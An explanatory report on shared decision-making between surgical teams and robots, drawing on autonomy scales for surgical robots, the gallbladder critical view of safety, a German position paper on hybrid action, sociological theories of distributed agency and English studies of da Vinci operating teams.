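# Do surgical teams and robots share decisions? Hybrid human-machine action in the operating room

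## What it could mean to share a decision in the operating room

In robotic surgery, a computer-controlled machine holds, guides or moves the instruments. It began in 1985, when surgeons used a robot arm in neurosurgery. By 2025, surgeons had completed more than 14 million procedures with the da Vinci robot alone, according to *SAGES tool for assessing robotic surgery systems (STARSS)* (Cha, Fuller and colleagues, 2025). The da Vinci's arms reproduce the hand movements of a surgeon at a console. Some newer machines show the surgeon where an instrument lies inside the body, some draw up a plan for the individual patient, and a few experimental ones choose the next step of an operation. The more of these tasks a machine does, the less clear it is that the surgical team makes the decisions alone.

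In medicine, "shared decision-making" normally means that a doctor and patient choose a treatment together, with the doctor explaining the options and the patient explaining what matters to them. Most of this happens before the operation, since a patient under general anaesthetic cannot take part. This report concerns the sharing of decisions between the surgical team and the machine during the operation.

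### Who decides what

The surgeon leads the operation, identifies the anatomy, decides where to cut and changes the plan if it fails. An assistant, often a surgeon in training, holds tissue out of the way and in keyhole surgery usually holds the camera too. The anaesthetist chooses the drugs, fluids and ventilation, and can tell the surgeon to pause or stop if the patient deteriorates. The scrub nurse works inside the sterile area, passes the instruments and keeps count of swabs and needles. The circulating nurse works outside it, fetches equipment, keeps the record and checks the count with the scrub nurse. If a swab is missing, even a senior surgeon ordinarily waits to close the wound until someone has looked for it.

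Authority in the operating room depends on what is being decided as well as on rank. Researchers who rate the skills of surgical staff take the same view. *Novel Assessments of Technical and Nontechnical Cardiac Surgery Quality*, a study protocol, lists separate rating schemes for surgeons, anaesthetists, scrub practitioners and perfusionists (who run the heart-lung machine), and decision-making is among the skills they assess. But these schemes rate individuals, and some choices belong to no individual. When a patient bleeds and the blood pressure falls, the surgeon sees the bleeding and the anaesthetist sees the pressure, and neither may have enough grounds to abandon the operation without the other. Theories of joint action disagree about what deciding together requires, so as a working definition, a team decision is a choice that people attribute to the surgical team as a whole and not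 only to one member.

### The duct

Gallbladder removal, one of the most common operations in general surgery, depends on one such choice. The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. It empties through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the main duct that carries bile from the liver to the gut. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon clips the cystic duct shut and cuts it, but must leave the main duct intact. Inflammation and scarring can make the two ducts hard to tell apart, and cutting the main duct by mistake causes serious harm that may take major surgery to repair.

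Surgeons guard against this with a rule called the critical view of safety. They clear the fat and scar tissue from the area, free the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and cut nothing until they see that only two structures, the cystic duct and the cystic artery, run into the gallbladder.

The team must therefore decide whether the duct in view is the one to clip and cut. Instead of clipping at once, the surgeon can go on dissecting, inject dye and take an X-ray of the ducts, call a colleague, or leave part of the gallbladder behind. The surgeon makes the final decision. But the assistant's pull on the gallbladder sets the angle from which everyone sees the duct, the anaesthetist knows whether the patient can tolerate another half hour, and the circulating nurse has to get the X-ray equipment into the room. An experienced scrub nurse who thinks the view is poor may hesitate before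 handing over the clips, and a sensible surgeon will notice the hesitation.

### Autonomy, control and decision

Engineers use "autonomy" to mean operational autonomy, a machine's capacity to carry out or choose actions without moment-to-moment human command. In moral philosophy, the word refers to moral autonomy, which is a person's capacity to act on their own reasons and answer for what they do.

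The cardiac pacemaker is highly autonomous, but nobody expects it to justify what it does. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place it at the top of the autonomy scale "in all but name" because it senses the heartbeat and acts on it for years with no clinician involved. A scrub nurse who passes clips on request has far less freedom of action at that moment, yet the nurse can object or refuse, and may later have to explain why they did neither.

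A surgeon and a robot can also share control without sharing a decision. In shared control, signals from the human and the robot combine to produce a single movement. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) places it between direct control, in which the robot only follows the surgeon's movements, and supervised autonomy, in which the surgeon gives high-level commands and the robot executes the motions. A common form is the virtual fixture, a software boundary that makes the robot arm resist when the surgeon steers towards it. Engineers could put such a boundary around the main bile duct. The instrument's path would then depend on both the surgeon's push and the arm's resistance, but the boundary would not determine whether to clip the other duct, and a person would have had to approve its position beforehand.

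In the reverse case, which matters more, the machine has a part in the decision even though the surgeon has complete control of the instrument. For example, software might colour one tube on the video screen and label it "cystic duct", and the surgeon might clip it by hand because of the label.

A robot can also take over choices made by the surgeon's assistant rather than the surgeon. Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, reviewed 32 studies of robots that act as independent assistants, and left out systems that only share control. About 70 per cent of them dealt with guiding the camera. A robot that picks the view does the assistant's job, while the lead surgeon keeps overall charge of the procedure. The evidence is early, since researchers ran these tests in simulation, on artificial models or on tissue outside the body.

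### Levels of autonomy

Operational autonomy is usually rated on a scale from 0 to 5. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed the scale in *Medical robotics*, after noting that self-driving cars had one and medical robots did not. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) refined the definitions in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* and applied them to the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older models that gained new clearances in those years. They screened 37,981 database records and found 49 robots. The table uses Lee and colleagues' definitions, with Yang and colleagues' hypothetical examples at levels 4 and 5.

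| Level | Division of work | Example | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon does everything, without robotic equipment | A hand-held clip applier | Outside the count |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement; the robot steadies, scales or limits it | The da Vinci | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon selects and specifies a task; the robot carries it out | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet | 4 |
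| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for the patient; the surgeon selects or revises one; the robot carries it out | TSolution One, which plans and mills bone for knee and hip implants | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot selects the plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves | A "robotic resident" under a senior surgeon | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot plans and performs the whole operation without needing approval | A "robotic surgeon" | 0 |

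Dental implant robots illustrate the step from level 1 to level 2. At level 1, as *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes it, the clinician holds the drill while the robot guides and restrains it. At level 2, the robot drills according to the plan while the clinician watches.

Lee and colleagues' count is still the reference point. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, relies on it and reports no level 4 or 5 device in clinical use. The count may understate the part machines play in surgical decisions. It puts 86 per cent of the robots at level 1, but it covers models, not operations, and excludes navigation systems that have no motorised part. A screen that shows the surgeon where the tip of an instrument lies is therefore not among the 49, though it can influence a decision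 far more than a tremor filter does.

Raters also disagree about which level a given machine belongs at. Yang and colleagues put remote-controlled robots at level 0, as does *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and De Momi, 2021). Lee and colleagues put them at level 1 because they reserve level 0 for non-robotic equipment. This difference is only in how the levels are numbered, but the dispute over bone-milling robots is more substantive. Lee and colleagues rate TSolution One at level 3 because the surgeon settles the plan, while Gumbs and colleagues rate robotic bone milling at level 4 because the machine, not the surgeon's hand, removes the bone.

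The 2017 and 2024 definitions also classify robots that select a plan and wait for the surgeon to approve it differently. The 2017 definitions put such robots at level 3. The 2024 definitions put them at level 4 and keep level 3 for robots that leave the selection to the surgeon. In effect, the two sets of definitions differ on whether approving a machine's choice is much the same as choosing.

### Four functions and two questions

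A single number cannot show whether a surgical team and a robot share a decision, because it combines several things that a machine can do. In May 2017 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, published a technical report, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, to guide manufacturers of medical equipment with some degree of autonomy. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) explains that the report describes autonomy through four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. The scale from 0 to 5 simplifies this description.

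Human decisions divide in a similar way. Researchers interviewed 27 consultant surgeons in Scotland about difficult cases, then built a rating scheme called NOTSS, for "Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons". *The Utility of Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons (NOTSS) as an Assessment Tool* lists three elements of decision-making: considering options, selecting and communicating one, and implementing it. The part of the scheme closest to monitoring is situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The surgeons' scheme also includes communicating, which the engineers' list lacks. If a surgeon decides to clip the duct but doesn't say so, the assistant and the nurse cannot yet object.

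A machine can take over these functions in any order, and it can take over only part of a function. Wang, Bai and Ren (2026), in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, propose a robot that would generate options, monitor the tissue and perform limited movements, while the surgeon chose the task. The surgeon and the robot would share the work of selection. The surgeon would decide that a flap of tissue needs pulling back, and the robot could choose among small variations in how to do so, within limits that people had approved in advance. When a team and a machine work together continuously like this and their contributions become hard to separate, it is called hybrid action.

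The four functions leave out who sets the goal of the operation and who answers for the result, so both questions have to be asked in every case. In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have clinicians define the task, and they want roles clear enough to show who initiated it, who stepped in when something went wrong and who remained accountable. George, in *Robotic Surgical Administrative Readiness*, imagines a hospital that has neglected this. Its robot misidentifies a tissue, and no record shows who approved the use of the algorithm or helps distinguish the surgeon's error from the software's. The surgeons in his example are well trained and get good results, so surgical skill does not settle who is accountable.

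### The duct again, with a machine

In the first case, the machine takes over only execution. The surgeon studies the anatomy, marks a point on the screen and tells the robot to place the clips there. The robot may do this more steadily than a human hand, or it may do it badly, but people have already decided which duct to clip. This case is the weakest candidate for a shared decision, although it looks the most like a robot operating.

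The machine can instead generate the options without ever touching the patient. Software marks the tube it classifies as the cystic duct and offers two options, clipping it now or dissecting further. The surgeon picks one and does the work by hand. The surgeon does make a real choice, but only between those two options unless he or she thinks of another. If the software has marked the main bile duct by mistake and nobody thinks of taking an X-ray, the surgeon may choose carefully and still injure the patient.

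With monitoring, the team makes its choice and the software checks the video for signs that the choice may be wrong, such as a third structure running into the gallbladder. An alert would lead the team to reconsider. The absence of an alert would also contribute to the decision, because it would tend to make the team more confident in its choice. That is a problem if the software has missed something. Much depends on whether the team uses the software as an additional check or stops looking for such signs itself.

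The case for calling a decision shared is strongest at selection, where the software rates the view as good enough and chooses clipping, and the surgeon only has to approve. A surgeon who rechecks the anatomy before approving makes the decision again, but one who approves because the software has been right the last two hundred times contributes much less. The two approvals look the same to an observer, and the operation note would record them the same way.

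In all these versions, people set the goal. The patient and surgeon agreed beforehand to remove the gallbladder, but during the operation the surgeon may have to leave part of it behind to keep the patient safe. The surgeon, not the software built to find and clip the duct, decides whether finding it is still worth the risk. If the clips end up on the wrong duct, the surgeon has to tell the patient the next morning, whichever functions the machine performed.

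## The argument that hybrid action shares decisions

In February 2018 the Braunschweig Scientific Society in Germany held a symposium on robots in operating rooms. Five speakers turned their talks into a joint position paper: Jochen Steil, a roboticist; Dominique Finas, a gynaecologist; Susanne Beck, a legal scholar; Arne Manzeschke, an ethicist; and Reinhold Haux, who works on hospital information systems. In *Robotic Systems in Operating Theaters*, Steil, Finas and colleagues (2019) concluded that hybrid action means that teams and machines share autonomous decisions, "at least to a certain extent".

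Each author wrote the part on his or her own field, and most of the reasoning behind the answer comes from Steil's part on robotics. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Assistance in the operating room is becoming continuous. The robot guides and corrects the surgeon's movements over long stretches, and software processes data for the team's decisions while the operation goes on.
2. A robot gets its "intelligent" functions from the hospital's networked information systems, so nobody can judge its role by looking at the arms alone.
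3. The contributions of people and machine therefore become hard to separate, especially in a team that communicates through the machine's displays.
4. The usual scales of robot autonomy assume a human and a machine that each do their own tasks, so they do not fit this kind of work.

Conclusion: in hybrid action, the team and the machine share decisions to some extent.

Steil contrasts this with full automation, an older ambition in surgical robotics. An observer can point to the moment when a robot takes over to mill bone for an implant, but there is no such moment when a machine steadies the surgeon's hand and supplies the picture on the screen for three hours. Steil also objects to "shared autonomy" and "supervised autonomy", terms that engineers introduced for closer cooperation, because they too start by dividing a task between two separate parties.

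He argues for all four premises. The conclusion, however, appears only in the closing section, for which all five authors are jointly responsible, and it begins with the words "We are convinced". Nothing between the premises and the conclusion explains how contributions that are hard to separate become a shared decision. The abstract even starts from "situations where actions and their decision-making are continuously shared", which is close to what the paper was supposed to establish. The authors also set out to explain in which sense hybrid action implies sharing, but they never specify the sense or the extent. They write in the closing section that a reasonable concept of hybrid action has yet to be constructed, which makes it hard to know what the concept implies.

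Their introduction says that a machine's acting "autonomously and intelligently" includes "providing the basis for human decisions". In that sense, a screen that gives the surgeon information is already acting autonomously, and it follows almost by definition that autonomous decisions are shared. This makes the conclusion easier to reach than it looks. Few people would dispute the claim in that form, but they would learn very little from it about who decides.

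The conclusion may still be true. This is a twelve-page position paper written to start a discussion between disciplines, and it can reasonably state a conviction. But anyone who wants to rely on the conclusion has to supply the missing step in the argument.

### The surgeon in full control

The da Vinci is the authors' main example, but its manufacturer, Intuitive, describes it very differently. Intuitive's web page for patients, *About da Vinci Systems*, says the word "robotic" misleads people because the surgeon performs the surgery, not the robot. Hospitals repeat this account. Adventist Health's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the system makes no decisions and nobody can program it to carry out a manoeuvre on its own.

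Steil and colleagues report that the robot's certification is based on this view of it as an advanced but remote-controlled tool. They concede that if this view is complete, it is clear who is responsible. But they object that it leaves out the rest of the team and the information systems around the robot.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the company's claim is about who moves the instruments and Steil's is mostly about where the team's information comes from. When it addresses surgeons instead of patients, Intuitive advertises technology that will help them "make better-informed decisions". In September 2025 it added a speedometer-style gauge to its newest model, the da Vinci 5, to show the force at the tip of the instrument. Another new feature lets the surgeon replay earlier moments of the operation without looking up from the console. A surgeon who eases off after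 seeing the gauge climb while she pulls on a gallbladder has controlled every movement, but she has also changed her mind because of a reading the machine supplied.

So the surgeon's full control of the instruments doesn't refute the argument, but the argument then depends on the information the system provides. Intuitive has been moving in the direction that Steil and colleagues expected. In July 2026 Intuitive (2026) set out a plan for AI in five layers, from data collection through guidance during operations to "supervised autonomy". Its researchers have built a dataset from surgical videos that records the reasoning behind surgeons' choices, including how they assess risks and plan the next step, and have used it to develop models that answer questions about surgery. The company still insists that the surgeon will keep control and remain accountable. That may well be right, but if such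 a model began to suggest next steps during an operation, the claim that "the system makes no decisions" would need a better defence than the one that works for a remote-controlled arm.

### Influence and taking part

Influencing a decision is not enough to share it. The blood-pressure monitor influences a surgeon who is deciding whether to clip a duct, and so does the clock if the patient is frail. If influence were enough, both would share the decision, and robots would have added nothing new.

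A pathologist is a better comparison. During some cancer operations, a pathologist examines a piece of tissue and phones the operating room to report that the tumour reaches the edge of the sample, so the surgeon removes more tissue. Most people would agree that the pathologist had a part in that choice, because the call ruled out stopping there, which the surgeon had been considering.

This suggests that, at a minimum, a machine that takes part in a decision must do some of the deciding for the patient on the table, by proposing an option, ruling one out or picking one. The force gauge doesn't meet this standard, because it displays the force and leaves the surgeon to judge what the reading means. If the manufacturer painted a red zone on the gauge, the display would begin to rule something out, but an engineer would have decided months earlier how much force is too much, and the machine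 would only be applying that decision. The case changes again if software learns the limit from thousands of recorded operations and adjusts it to the tissue in view, because no engineer would have chosen the limit the surgeon sees.

By this standard, the da Vinci that Steil and colleagues discussed in 2019 gives their conclusion weak support. It filtered and scaled movements and provided a magnified view. These functions affect what a surgeon can do and notice, but they don't propose anything. Their stronger evidence concerns AI that would be involved in the whole cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and they presented that largely as an expectation. They also thought that displays change the roles within a team and the value of each member's expertise. Interviews with da Vinci teams can test that claim better than a position paper can, because it is about what happens in real operating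 rooms.

### Contributions that are hard to separate

Two parties can share a decision even when everyone knows exactly what each contributed. For example, when a surgeon and an anaesthetist together abandon an operation because of bleeding, each one's contribution is clear.

If a virtual fixture guards the main bile duct, a nurse watching the screen can't tell how much of the instrument's path is due to the surgeon and how much to the software. But the control computer has to process both signals to produce the movement. Steil and colleagues themselves point out that a robot's control system generates detailed data about the procedure, and they worry about who will own it. Those data can make the two contributions easier to tell apart afterwards, so human and machine may seem to merge only because observers lack a record of what each contributed.

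It is harder to separate the machine's contribution from the surgeon's in her judgement. After two hours of looking at an image that software has enhanced and labelled, she may have no idea what she would have concluded from the bare picture, and nobody could find out from a log. This is probably the best case for Steil's claim that the boundary blurs. Yet after years of training, a surgeon can't separate her own judgement from her teachers' either, and nobody thinks that her old professor shares today's decision about the duct. Her judgement depends on what formed it, but whether the machine also shared in the decision depends on what it did that day.

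The argument also has an internal tension. Sharing requires at least two parties, and the conclusion refers to humans "on the one hand" and machines "on the other hand", but Steil faults the autonomy scales for assuming a clear distinction between the two. If that distinction disappeared, a single hybrid agent would remain, with no one to share decisions with. On a charitable reading, the surgeon and the robot remain distinct while their contributions to a given act blend. That reading is consistent, but only the contributions are blurred, so the argument still needs an account of which contributions count as deciding.

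Steil has a good point about the scales, since Lee and colleagues' count leaves out navigation screens. However, the failure of a scale shows only that people need a better one. Asking separately who generated the options and who selected one is a better start, and it allows the answer "both". Steil would probably reply that as AI spreads through the whole process, the answer will always be "both". If so, the list of functions would no longer distinguish between cases, and investigators would have to look at how much of each function the machine performed.

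### Who flies the plane

The best defense of the paper's argument comes from the sociology of technology. The paper describes hybrid action as in the spirit of earlier work on "hybrid systems" by the philosopher Christoph Hubig and on "hybrid agency" by the sociologist Werner Rammert. Rammert's work supplies much of what the paper lacks, because he distinguishes degrees of agency and says where the idea stops being useful.

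Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, concludes that flying an Airbus full of tourists to Tenerife is the act of a whole "hybrid constellation" of people, machines and programs, not just the pilot. The pilot relies on a co-pilot and air traffic controllers, the airline chose the route and departure time, and for most of the flight the autopilot measures and corrects height, speed and direction. Rammert calls this distributed agency, meaning that the activities that make up one action are spread over many places.

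Rammert then separates three levels of agency. At the level of causality, something merely has an effect, and it makes no difference whether a bank clerk or a cash machine hands over the money. At the level of contingency, a person or machine selects among options and could have acted otherwise. The level of intentionality covers acts that people explain by beliefs and aims. Rammert accepts that a chess program can't literally intend to win, but he wants researchers to study when people describe and control machines in terms of beliefs and aims instead of settling the matter by definition.

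Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer's favourite illustration is the car brake. In their essay in *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action"), a driver presses the pedal of an "intelligent" brake, but the pressure doesn't go straight to the wheels. An on-board computer works out the speed, the weight of the car and the friction at each wheel, then turns the driver's command into a different one that keeps the car from skidding. Control over what happens is then spread across the driver, the chips and the programs. The two sociologists call this the machine's *Mit-Handeln*, its "acting along" with the human, though they grant that machines don't act as people do.

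Steil and colleagues could use this to answer the objections above. A decision would be shared in their sense if the team and the machine each did part of the work of reaching it, and if the machine selected among options rather than merely having an effect. The robot would not need to have reasons or resemble a colleague. They could add that critics hold machines to a standard that surgeons often fail to meet. Rammert cites an estimate that people act with reflected intentions only about five per cent of the time, and an experienced surgeon surely clips many ducts out of habit.

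This is a good reply, and it makes "to a certain extent" much more precise, but it also rules out the paper's main example. Rammert warns that describing simple devices in terms of agency adds nothing to the ordinary vocabulary of mechanics, and that the same may be true of devices that merely react through feedback. An arm that reproduces a surgeon's hand movements and filters out the tremor belongs with these devices. Rammert's approach therefore supports the conclusion for software that proposes or selects, but is roughly consistent with the manufacturer's own account of the remote-controlled robot.

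A further difficulty is that taking part in an action is much easier than taking part in a decision within it, so an argument for distributed action doesn't automatically extend to shared decisions. In the Airbus example, Rammert counts the airline and the tourist industry among those who make the flight happen, and notes that it needs more than 200 paying passengers. If the pilot diverts to another airport because of fog, the passengers are still part of the flight, but they had no part in the decision to divert. The brake example has the same limitation. The driver decided to slow down, and the computer settled how hard to brake each wheel. The machine has some choice, but only over the means of carrying out a decision the driver had already made.

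Rammert himself observes that people who act from routine can switch to reflection when something goes wrong, so habit does not make the surgeon equivalent to the machine either. A surgeon who has clipped hundreds of ducts without much thought can stop at the next one and ask the assistant whether it is really the cystic duct.

Sociologists have continued to develop the approach. Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, applies it to current AI and likewise distinguishes levels of the capacity to act. Rammert (2025), in *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology*, examines how control is distributed and how it is attributed, and the two can differ. A hospital may attribute a whole operation to the surgeon in its records even though the deciding was spread across the people in the room and several computers. This distinction may be the sociologists' most useful contribution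 here, since it explains how the manufacturer and Steil can both describe the same operation accurately.

### Robots as users of the hospital's records

In his part of the paper, Haux makes a more practical proposal. A large hospital runs thousands of connected computers with about a hundred application systems, and Haux thinks its information specialists would be making a serious mistake if they treated a surgical robot as one more device, like an X-ray machine. An X-ray machine only produces images for people to look at and store, whereas a robot increasingly takes an active part in treatment. It may therefore need access to the patient's diagnoses, medication and allergies, and perhaps decision support of its own. For this reason, Steil and colleagues want hospitals to regard robots as *users* of the information system, as doctors and nurses are. They would extend this to "intelligent"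 beds and hospital rooms.

The gallbladder operation shows why it makes sense to treat the software as a user of patient records. Software that can suggest injecting dye and taking an X-ray of the ducts should be able to check the patient's record for an allergy to the dye. Otherwise it might suggest an option that the anaesthetist would have to reject at once. Treating the software as a user would also give the hospital a reason to decide which records the software may read and to log what it looks up, as hospitals do with staff.

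Being a user only requires access to the hospital information system. A billing clerk uses it all day without making any surgical decisions. User status also isn't a legal status, unlike the "electronic person" that Beck discusses in the paper's legal part as a way of paying for damage. Whether a machine is active or passive is a poor guide to its influence on a decision. An X-ray of the bile ducts may determine whether the surgeon clips, while the movements of the robot arm holding the clip applier have no effect on that decision. Access matters to the argument because a machine that can read the record can offer options suited to the patient, which is a step towards taking part in the choice.

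### May the team say no?

The ethicist Manzeschke raises the question that matters most in practice: if an expert system has searched every relevant database, faster than any human could, and recommends the "best" treatment for a patient, may the surgical team do something else? If professional standards and the threat of compensation claims rule that out, he asks, won't people become more and more dependent on the machine? He doesn't answer, and he leaves open whether depending on a faster calculator threatens human responsibility at all.

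Whether "sharing" is the right word depends on how free the team is to reject the recommendation. A team that must follow it has handed over the choice and is carrying it out, while one that can ignore it without consequences has received advice. Real teams would usually fall in between, free to depart from the recommendation but expected to explain themselves if the patient did badly.

Surgeons already use clinical guidelines that work like this, and nobody describes a guideline as a participant in the operation. A surgeon who departs from a guideline can explain that it was written for the typical patient and that this patient is different. That defence is weaker if she departs from the result of a system that has supposedly taken the differences into account. She would have to show what the system missed, perhaps within a minute or two and without knowing how it reached its result.

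Measurement can also put pressure on surgeons. Steil expects robots to collect enough data to score surgeons' skill automatically, and thinks that those who pay for surgery will want to use the scores to cut costs or tie payment to quality. He adds that assistive systems set norms without anyone announcing them. A surgeon whose score drops whenever she leaves the recommended path is still allowed to leave it, but she will probably do so less often.

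In 2017, a committee of the European Parliament recommended that humans keep control over intelligent machines at all times, and that advanced robots carry a "black box" recording what they do and the logic behind it. Manzeschke doubts that a person could retrace the steps of a self-learning program from such a record. Even a readable record would mainly help investigators afterwards, too late for the surgeon, who needs the reasons before she cuts.

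Finas, the only surgeon among the five, adds the condition that if the robot breaks down, the staff must be able to detach it from the patient and finish the operation by conventional keyhole or open surgery. She worries that they will lose this skill as robots do more of the work. Losing it would also make a team less free to refuse a recommendation, because surgeons who have rarely operated without the machine may be unable to carry out the alternative they prefer.

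## How the da Vinci robot changes who knows and decides what

Steil and colleagues thought that a surgical robot changes the roles within a team even when it only follows commands. Before they wrote, researchers in England had already interviewed and filmed teams that used the da Vinci. The findings support much of the claim and show how a robot can change the way a team makes decisions without making any itself.

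### At the console

The surgeon sits at a console away from the patient. Three or four jointed arms on a bedside cart hold the camera and instruments, and another cart holds supporting equipment such as the light source. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a page for patients and clinicians, describes such a device as "not actually a robot" because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control.

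The instruments enter the body through small cuts, as in ordinary keyhole surgery. The surgeon works a pair of handles with three fingers of each hand, and the instruments repeat the movements inside the patient. Software filters out tremors and slight jerks, as Hannover Medical School explains in *The control panel*. The software also scales movements down by a fixed ratio, as a gear does. At 2.5 to 1, the hand moves 2.5 centimetres for every centimetre the instrument's tip moves. In the laboratory comparison *Surgical robotics*, people were no more accurate with filtering alone than with ordinary keyhole instruments, but scaling made them clearly more accurate, so much of the precision comes from scaling.

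The surgeon leans into a viewer that magnifies the inside of the body and shows each eye its own image, which gives a sense of depth. Intuitive also tried "open" consoles with external screens but found the picture less clear and less three-dimensional, according to *Problem Solver*, the company's article on the console's design. But the viewer blocks the surgeon's view of the room. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (2026), a review, reports that the console typically stands two to five metres from the patient and suggests that an open console may reduce the surgeon's isolation.

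The da Vinci robot shifts work from the assistant to the surgeon, but it never chooses a surgical step. The surgeon moves the camera and up to three instruments herself, so she can hold the gallbladder at whatever angle she likes, and the assistant has less influence on how the duct looks. However, the surgeon can't see the patient or her colleagues directly, and on models before 2024 she also has no sense of touch.

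### What the teams said

Randell, Alvarado and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Robotic Surgery on Decision Making*, asked surgical teams how this arrangement affects surgeons' decisions. Between January and August 2014 they held 44 interviews at nine English hospitals that used the robot for colorectal surgery. They spoke to 12 surgeons, 5 trainee surgeons, 6 anaesthetists, 13 nurses, 7 operating department practitioners (whose work overlaps with that of nurses) and a manager. The interviewers presented ideas from earlier research, such as that the robot makes surgeons less aware of the room, and asked interviewees whether each idea matched their experience.

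Most of the surgeons thought the console could reduce their situation awareness, and some spoke of "tunnel vision". One explained that if the surgeon asks the assistant to suck away fluid and nothing happens, the surgeon doesn't know whether the assistant is having trouble or why. The surgeons disagreed about how much this matters. One wanted a second surgeon present as a "wing man" and would have worried without one, while another felt "vastly less aware" of the room but didn't think it affected the operation. Only two said their awareness was not reduced, and one of those made a point of asking the team from time to time how the patient was.

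The rest of the team saw their job as being the surgeon's "eyes and ears". They talked more about reporting on the robot than on the patient, the reverse of what Randell and her colleagues had expected. The robot's arms can knock into each other outside the body, and a surgeon may discover this only when an instrument stops moving as it should. On one occasion, a nurse stepped in to stop the arms from hitting a patient's head.

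The surgeons were much less troubled by the missing sense of touch. Several had made mistakes early on, such as snapping a stitch by pulling too hard, but they had learned to judge tension by looking at the tissue. Most were used to keyhole surgery, which had already taught them to work with less touch. Early users elsewhere complained more. *Time-series and thematic analyses of clinical utilities and operational issues* (2026) lists the loss of touch as a problem in 16 of 19 early da Vinci studies.

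Interviews are an awkward way to study awareness, because surgeons cannot report what they never noticed. The method may also have biased the answers, since the interviewers presented their own ideas first. At each hospital, a surgeon helped choose the other interviewees, which could have left out staff who got on badly with that surgeon. Many of the surgeons were still learning to use the robot, so some of the effects they attributed to the console may have come from inexperience. Randell and colleagues acknowledged that interviews alone could not settle the question, and went on to observe operations.

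### What observers saw

Randell, Honey and colleagues (2017), in *A realist process evaluation of robot-assisted surgery*, observed 22 rectal cancer operations, 16 of them with the robot, at four English hospital trusts. They recorded 52 hours of video and used a standard scale to rate how well each team monitored events. The ratings did not fall as the robot's share of the operation rose, and surgeons at the console often joined the conversation in the room. The researchers concluded that using the robot did not appear to reduce surgeons' overall awareness, contrary to what most surgeons had said in interviews.

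This is less reassuring than it sounds because the study rated the surgeon and first assistant together, so an alert assistant could make up for something the surgeon had missed. The study also covered only 22 operations, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

The observers did find specific gaps in surgeons' awareness. Surgeons lost track of whether the robot's arms were clashing, which happened at least once in most of the robotic operations. A surgeon would also use an instrument to hold tissue aside, move the camera elsewhere and then have to search for the instrument. Moving an instrument that nobody can see is dangerous. Both experienced surgeons and beginners lost instruments this way, although urologists, who work in a smaller space, thought it was less of a problem for them. In one operation two trainees swapped places, and the surgeon found out only when he asked the wrong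 one a question.

Sometimes the surgeon noticed a problem before the team did. Gas holds the abdomen open during keyhole surgery, and several times the surgeon saw the working space shrink and asked whether the gas was leaking. But one surgeon in the study thought he would have caught such problems earlier at the bedside, where he could have seen a kinked tube instead of having to infer the cause from its effect on the picture at the console.

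### Asking and answering

At an ordinary operating table, a surgeon can say "clip applier" and watch the nurse reach for it. In the robotic operations that Randell and colleagues filmed, surgeons often had to say more. They used the assistant's name to get attention, made the request in stages as the instrument came into view, and needed a spoken reply about anything that happened off the screen.

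In one recording, the surgeon has a blood vessel in position and wants to close it quickly, so he asks for a clip. The scrub nurse turns to get it before he finishes asking, and three seconds later has it loaded and ready. The surgeon can't see any of this, and the silence gives him reason to wonder whether anyone heard him. He asks where the clip is, and the first assistant tells him it's coming.

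Staff answered questions more readily than they volunteered information. In interviews they had described speaking up as part of the job, but the observers found that the surgeon began nearly all the conversations with the team. Colleagues warned about the robot's arms clashing, and once about a gas leak, but offered little else. They may have had nothing else to report, but staff began conversations much more often at one hospital where the surgeon encouraged people to speak and the team talked about working without the usual hierarchy. Friendly relations alone did not have this effect at other hospitals. People seem to need some sign that an interruption is welcome, and a surgeon gives few signs while looking into the viewer.

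The extra talking that robotic surgery requires takes effort. Lee, Greenway and Schutz (2024), in *What do nurses experience in communication when assisting in robotic surgery*, reviewed 25 papers, 17 of which linked the surgeon's physical separation from the team to a need for more talk about specific tasks. In 11, the team also had to discuss information from the machine. The review describes nurses who watch the robot's arms, deal with faults, guide new colleagues and check instructions with a surgeon they may struggle to hear. But only four of the papers were both written by nurses and mainly about nurses, so most of what researchers know about this burden comes from studies of the whole team. Findings are also mixed on whether isolation at the console harms the surgeon's awareness or mainly helps concentration.

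More recent work has not resolved the disagreement. In *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery*, Nyein, Canady and colleagues (2025) found general agreement across 54 studies that robotic teams must communicate more explicitly. They also found that "communication" could mean the length of a delay, the transfer of an image or someone's opinion of how well the team talked. This makes it hard to combine the results, and even harder to tell how much a missed message affects patients.

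### Deciding to stop

The separation can affect the decision to abandon the robot and open the patient up, which surgeons call conversion. Conversion may be urgent, as when a large vessel bleeds, or it may come after hours of slow progress.

Some people interviewed in 2014 suspected that a surgeon sitting comfortably might persist longer before converting to open surgery. One surgeon thought he might carry on because he was less aware of time at the console. Another said he would persist longer in ordinary keyhole surgery, where he had more experience and confidence. Others thought conversion was a technical matter that had little to do with comfort. Randell and colleagues listed fewer conversions as a possible benefit, since open surgery is harder on the patient, but persistence is only a benefit if carrying on is the right choice. When the researchers observed operations, they examined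 whether the console reduced tiredness and stress but not whether it changed when surgeons converted, so the idea that comfort delays conversion remains a plausible guess.

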